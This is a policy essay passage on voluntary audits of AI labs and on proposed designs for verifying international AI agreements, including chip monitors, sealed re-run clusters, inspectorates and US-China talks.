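The scale lets readers quickly tell how much an audit can prove, which would answer much of Desai's complaint about narrow audits that look like broad ones. It would also make it harder for a company to advertise a level 1 audit as a full examination. But the levels describe how thorough the audit was, so a lab could receive a level 2 audit and fail it. A published report should therefore state both the level and the result.

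Commercial standards are developing in the meantime. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now jointly offer a service that examines a company's security controls and runs technical tests on its agents. The testers repeat their work every quarter because agents change quickly. This is more demanding than an annual certificate, but the service is designed for businesses that sell or use agents, and a government could not use it to determine whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

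### The case for starting voluntarily

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start", and its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. There are good reasons to begin with voluntary audits. If Congress wrote a detailed audit standard today, it might lock in tests that stop being useful within a year. Voluntary audits would let companies and auditors find out which checks are practical, how long they take and what access they require. Auditors could also hire and train people before a law created a sudden demand for them.

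Company accounting developed in much the same way. The economist George Benston found that about 82 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926. When Congress made outside audits mandatory in the 1930s, it could rely on an existing profession.

Another argument for letting companies hire their own auditors is speed. The six companies should have auditors within weeks, while Warner's bill has not passed either house. Trump has a point when he says it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". In its first year, a government agency with a new mandate and few staff might produce worse audits than a good private evaluator.

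Voluntary audits could become an excuse not to write the law. On the day of the signing, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, praised the companies' statement of principles but did not commit to any legislation. If companies spent two years under easy audits, they would also have a lenient standard to defend when Congress returned to the subject. The accountants' example is less encouraging than it looks, because Congress put a public body in charge of checking auditors only after Enron collapsed, nearly 70 years after the first federal audit requirement.

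Voluntary auditing is a worthwhile start if outsiders can learn from it. The companies could publish each auditor's name, its other business with the company, what it was allowed to see, what it left out and its main findings, with secrets removed. They could also let a public institute repeat some of the tests. The companies could write these terms into the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December, without waiting for Congress or a mature standard.

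## What an international AI inspectorate would ask of companies

An auditor working for an American lab is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government, even if it reassures the lab's directors and customers. If the two countries agreed to limit how they train or use advanced AI, each would want its own evidence that the other's companies were complying. No such agreement exists, but several research groups have worked out how governments could verify compliance with one, and what they would need from chip makers, data-centre operators and labs.

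Three groups have produced the most detailed designs. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote most of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a team led from Oxford, examines which kinds of agreement governments could verify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the 2024 study of verification mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart, as well as a draft treaty. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and its treaty would halt progress towards such systems. The other two groups want checks that would work for many kinds of rules.

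### What each company would have to provide

The RAND-led design has six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The checks would apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out nearly all universities and small companies.

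Chip makers would have the most engineering to do. Besides supporting location checks, Nvidia would have to build chips that run only verified system software and keep a record of their work. A foreign government would have little reason to trust those features, so the RAND-led team wants open designs and a way to scan a finished chip and compare it with its blueprint. Chip factories such as TSMC's might also have to let inspectors in to count the chips they make. Wasil and colleagues describe such inspections as one of ten methods.

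Data-centre operators would have to open their buildings to inspectors, accept cameras, let inspectors attach devices to the equipment, and list that equipment. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests a confidential inventory of chips, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. She rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

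Labs would declare their models, data and code, and make their researchers available for interviews. Wasil and colleagues would also let inspectors audit documents and training records, and possibly review code.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would demand the most of companies. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Halden Analytics, the invented company that wanted 8,000 H100s for 60 days, would reach the upper limit in just over four days. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would take about three weeks to reach the lower limit and nearly six years to reach the upper one.

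Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²², which 16 chips could do in under three months. MIRI therefore wants to ban some AI research as well, and to check the ban by interviewing researchers, who may number in the tens of thousands. This is the weakest part of the plan, because research ideas are much easier to hide from inspectors than chips are.

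### Checking one training run

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that specialists at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a basic design. The company would declare what its chips are doing, and the inspectorate would check the declaration using devices fitted in the data centre and a separate, sealed group of computers that lets very little data out.

Suppose a treaty allows Halden's 60-day run but requires the company to prove that it trained only the model it declared. Halden saves its code, its training data and a snapshot of the model every ten minutes. It keeps these files encrypted in its own storage and gives the inspectorate a hash of each one. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so Halden reveals almost nothing about the contents but cannot swap the file later without detection.

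Taps on the cables between the chips record fingerprints of the traffic, and meters record the power supply. Engineers from both sides have examined and sealed these devices.

The run contains 8,640 ten-minute segments. When it ends, the inspectors pick 60 at random, and Halden sends the files for those segments to the sealed cluster, which both sides guard. For each segment, the cluster starts from the first snapshot, repeats the ten minutes of training and compares the result with the next snapshot and the taps' record. It has to allow for tiny differences, because chips do not always round numbers the same way. Only a pass or fail for each segment leaves the building, and the inspectors never see the model. Both sides then confirm that the cluster's memory has been wiped. Nuclear specialists have proposed a similar approach for enrichment plants, with an instrument that would report only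 whether a human needed to look.

If Halden had used its chips for something else in 5 percent of the segments, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Repeating 60 segments takes 80,000 chip-hours, or about a week on a cluster of 500 similar chips. The cluster can therefore be much smaller than the data centre it checks. Inspectors could also use it to test the finished model for dangerous abilities without releasing the weights.

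A careful cheat would complete the declared work and hide extra work in the time left over. Halden declared that it used 34 percent of its chips' top speed. If it could reach 40 percent, it would finish the declared training in 51 days and have nine days left. In nine days its 8,000 chips could do about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice MIRI's limit for a banned run. To catch this, inspectors need a good estimate of how fast an honest company could have finished, and the RAND-led team lists making that estimate as an unsolved research problem. The taps and meters would help, since working chips use more power than idle ones.

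The re-run also would not reveal any data centres that Halden never declared. Governments would have to look for those using data on chip sales and electricity use, satellite images and informants.

### What is ready now

| Check | Who must cooperate | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Operators | Almost immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
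| Interviews and whistleblowing | Labs | With little preparation, but with uncertain results, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
| A monitor attached to each chip | Operators and labs | Design and testing in under two years, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate |
| Special hardware in data centres plus a jointly trusted facility | Operators and labs | Within a few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |
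| Security features built into chips | Chip makers | No date; old chips might need replacing, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to be limited even then, because armies will not let a rival study the weapons closely.

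The two years that Scher and Thiergart estimated for a chip monitor have passed. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports that work on related devices has reached the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system that taps and re-runs the work of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an obvious interest in promoting this technology, but publishing failures is the right way to find out whether it works. Monitoring one rack is still much easier than monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and an owner who wants to cheat.

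Another method needs only small changes to existing equipment. Operators could wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger updates that groups of chips exchange in a big training run. An operator could then show that it was only serving customers without revealing its code. The growth of reinforcement learning has probably weakened this check, because a lab can generate practice answers on one set of chips and send the text to another set for training.

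These timetables depend on effort that has hardly begun. About 40 people attended the Berkeley workshop, and Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. If governments wanted an agreement next year, they would have to rely mostly on visits, interviews and spying.

### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers linked to the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, looked for guidance in older treaties. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases and used inspectors from an institution in 4.9 percent. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 percent of cases.

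Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This makes sense, since a permanent organisation can spread the cost of cameras and sensors over many sites and years. But the percentages rest on few cases. The database has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9 percent of the two-country ones is at most four. The analysis was also produced at a two-day research event, and it counts what negotiators chose without measuring how well it worked.

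Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a global AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. They would copy the OPCW's way of involving industry, and take the technical design from the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban through a network of 337 facilities. Their plan has three layers:

- A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with any readings that companies volunteered.
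- Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or a member's request, and would visit the largest sites routinely.
- An unexplained anomaly in computing use could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

A first agreement may not need a global body, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. The database suggests that the two would probably send their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored the trucks leaving it, while their counterparts did the same in Utah. MIRI's draft combines the two approaches. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the United States and China would sit on an executive council and keep the right to verify independently.

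### Paying inspectors and keeping them current

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would also train people the labs want to hire. The OPCW loses experience because it limits most staff to seven years, and if an AI inspectorate had the same limit, its inspectors would regularly go back to the companies they had just been checking.

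The inspectorate could afford to pay more. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about a fifth of the price of the 8,000 chips in Halden's order. It would be harder to persuade member states to pay an inspector several times what their own diplomats earn. But technicians can count chips and check seals, so the inspectorate could save the high salaries for the people who design the tests and judge suspicious results.

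Keeping the rules current may be harder. Chemical inspectors still follow procedures from 1997 because chemical weapons have changed little, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A treaty that needed fresh ratification for each new threshold would soon be useless. MIRI's draft would allow thresholds to be changed after the treaty took effect, with the approval of only a few governments. This is quick, but the other members would have to accept rules that the United States and China can rewrite.

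### Should companies help design the checks?

Many people at the labs want to help. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his researchers had helped shape the statement, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and he has discussed the tools with the White House.

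The labs' help would be valuable because only they know how a modern training run behaves from minute to minute, how often it crashes, and which details a competitor could exploit. Chemical companies supplied similar practical knowledge when they helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Amodo wants companies and governments to advise on which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim each.

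The danger is greater than it was with chemicals, because AI companies might build the instruments as well as comment on the rules. An engineer who designs a monitor knows best how to fool it, and a government could order its chip makers to leave a hidden weakness. The RAND-led team names untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for features inside chips. China would be foolish to rely on a monitor that only Nvidia had examined, and so would the United States if only Huawei had examined it.

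Companies should help decide what inspectors need to see and what they must not see, and run early trials in their own data centres. Engineers from the rival governments should choose the devices, take samples apart and run the sealed cluster. A good reason to develop taps first is that they sit outside the chip, so governments can share them in this way more easily than a feature built into a chip with billions of transistors.

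### Would governments let inspectors in?

Technical proposals tend to assume that a government has already agreed to open its data centres. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, though technology also set limits. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, the Soviets would accept no more than three, and the two sides settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats the gap between the two positions as a warning for AI.

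Data centres are at least as sensitive. The same building may hold a company's model weights, customers' records and military work, so an inspector looking for banned training might see all three. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Taps and sealed clusters could also make inspections easier to accept, because fewer foreigners would need to enter the building. But these tools are not ready, so the first agreement might require the most intrusive visits when the two sides trust each other least.

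Governments can do some checking without permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. These sources could reveal a very large secret data centre, but its owner might hide it underground or inside a power station. The same sources would reveal much less about what a known data centre was computing.

### Automatic alarms

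Automatic triggers are a response to governments' failure to request inspections. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that such requests are especially unlikely when the suspected country has a powerful ally.

But false alarms could overwhelm the inspectorate. Suppose it monitors 500 large data centres, and each one gives a false alarm in 1 percent of weeks. That is 260 false alarms a year, more than the 200 industry inspections the OPCW completed in 2025. A hostile government might also tamper with the power readings from a rival's data centre to set off an alarm, then use the resulting inspection to look around.

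A sensible compromise would be for an alarm to automatically require the operator to explain itself within, say, 48 hours and hand over the relevant records. If a re-run did not support the explanation, inspectors would visit without needing a vote. Shutting down chips should always need human approval from more than one side. The RAND-led team recommends this for any monitoring tool that can also enforce the rules, since whoever controlled it could otherwise switch off another country's data centres.

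### When a powerful state breaks the rules

Even a perfect inspection produces only a finding, which does not guarantee enforcement. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened when the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with determined states. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding that it had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW had not officially investigated the allegation when Wasil wrote that November.

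An AI treaty would be hard to enforce through the Security Council from the start, because the United States and China both have vetoes and would both have companies of their own to protect. But each is strong enough to respond to the other without the council, by imposing sanctions or resuming the training it had given up. A treaty between the two could work that way for as long as both preferred it to a race. Smaller countries would have no such leverage over either.

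Wasil still thinks inspectorates are useful, because they give governments evidence they could not easily gather alone. He expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, and suggests that an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research, perhaps decades, rather than to last forever. This aim is more realistic, but inspectors would still have to detect a violation early enough for other governments to react. If a company already has thousands of chips, that could leave only days.

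### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

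On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

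These public accounts don't mention inspections, declarations or monitoring devices. The military pledge is among the hardest AI promises to check, since neither army is likely to show the other how its weapons make decisions. An exchange of testing methods is a more promising start, because both governments need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model before they can verify a limit on one. Even that may be slow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. It predicts that a flexible set of channels will emerge over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

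Researchers are ahead of their governments on AI verification. Cankaya found almost no community in mainland China working on AI treaty verification, but on 24 November Chinese and Western scholars jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove some facts about a model's use without revealing its weights or data. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures.

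The American and Chinese governments could begin with a joint trial, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when each country's scientists measured the other's nuclear tests. American and Chinese engineers could train a small model with public code and data, then re-run a sample of the training in a cluster that both sides had examined. Neither country would have to reveal any secrets, and a company in each country could supply the chips.
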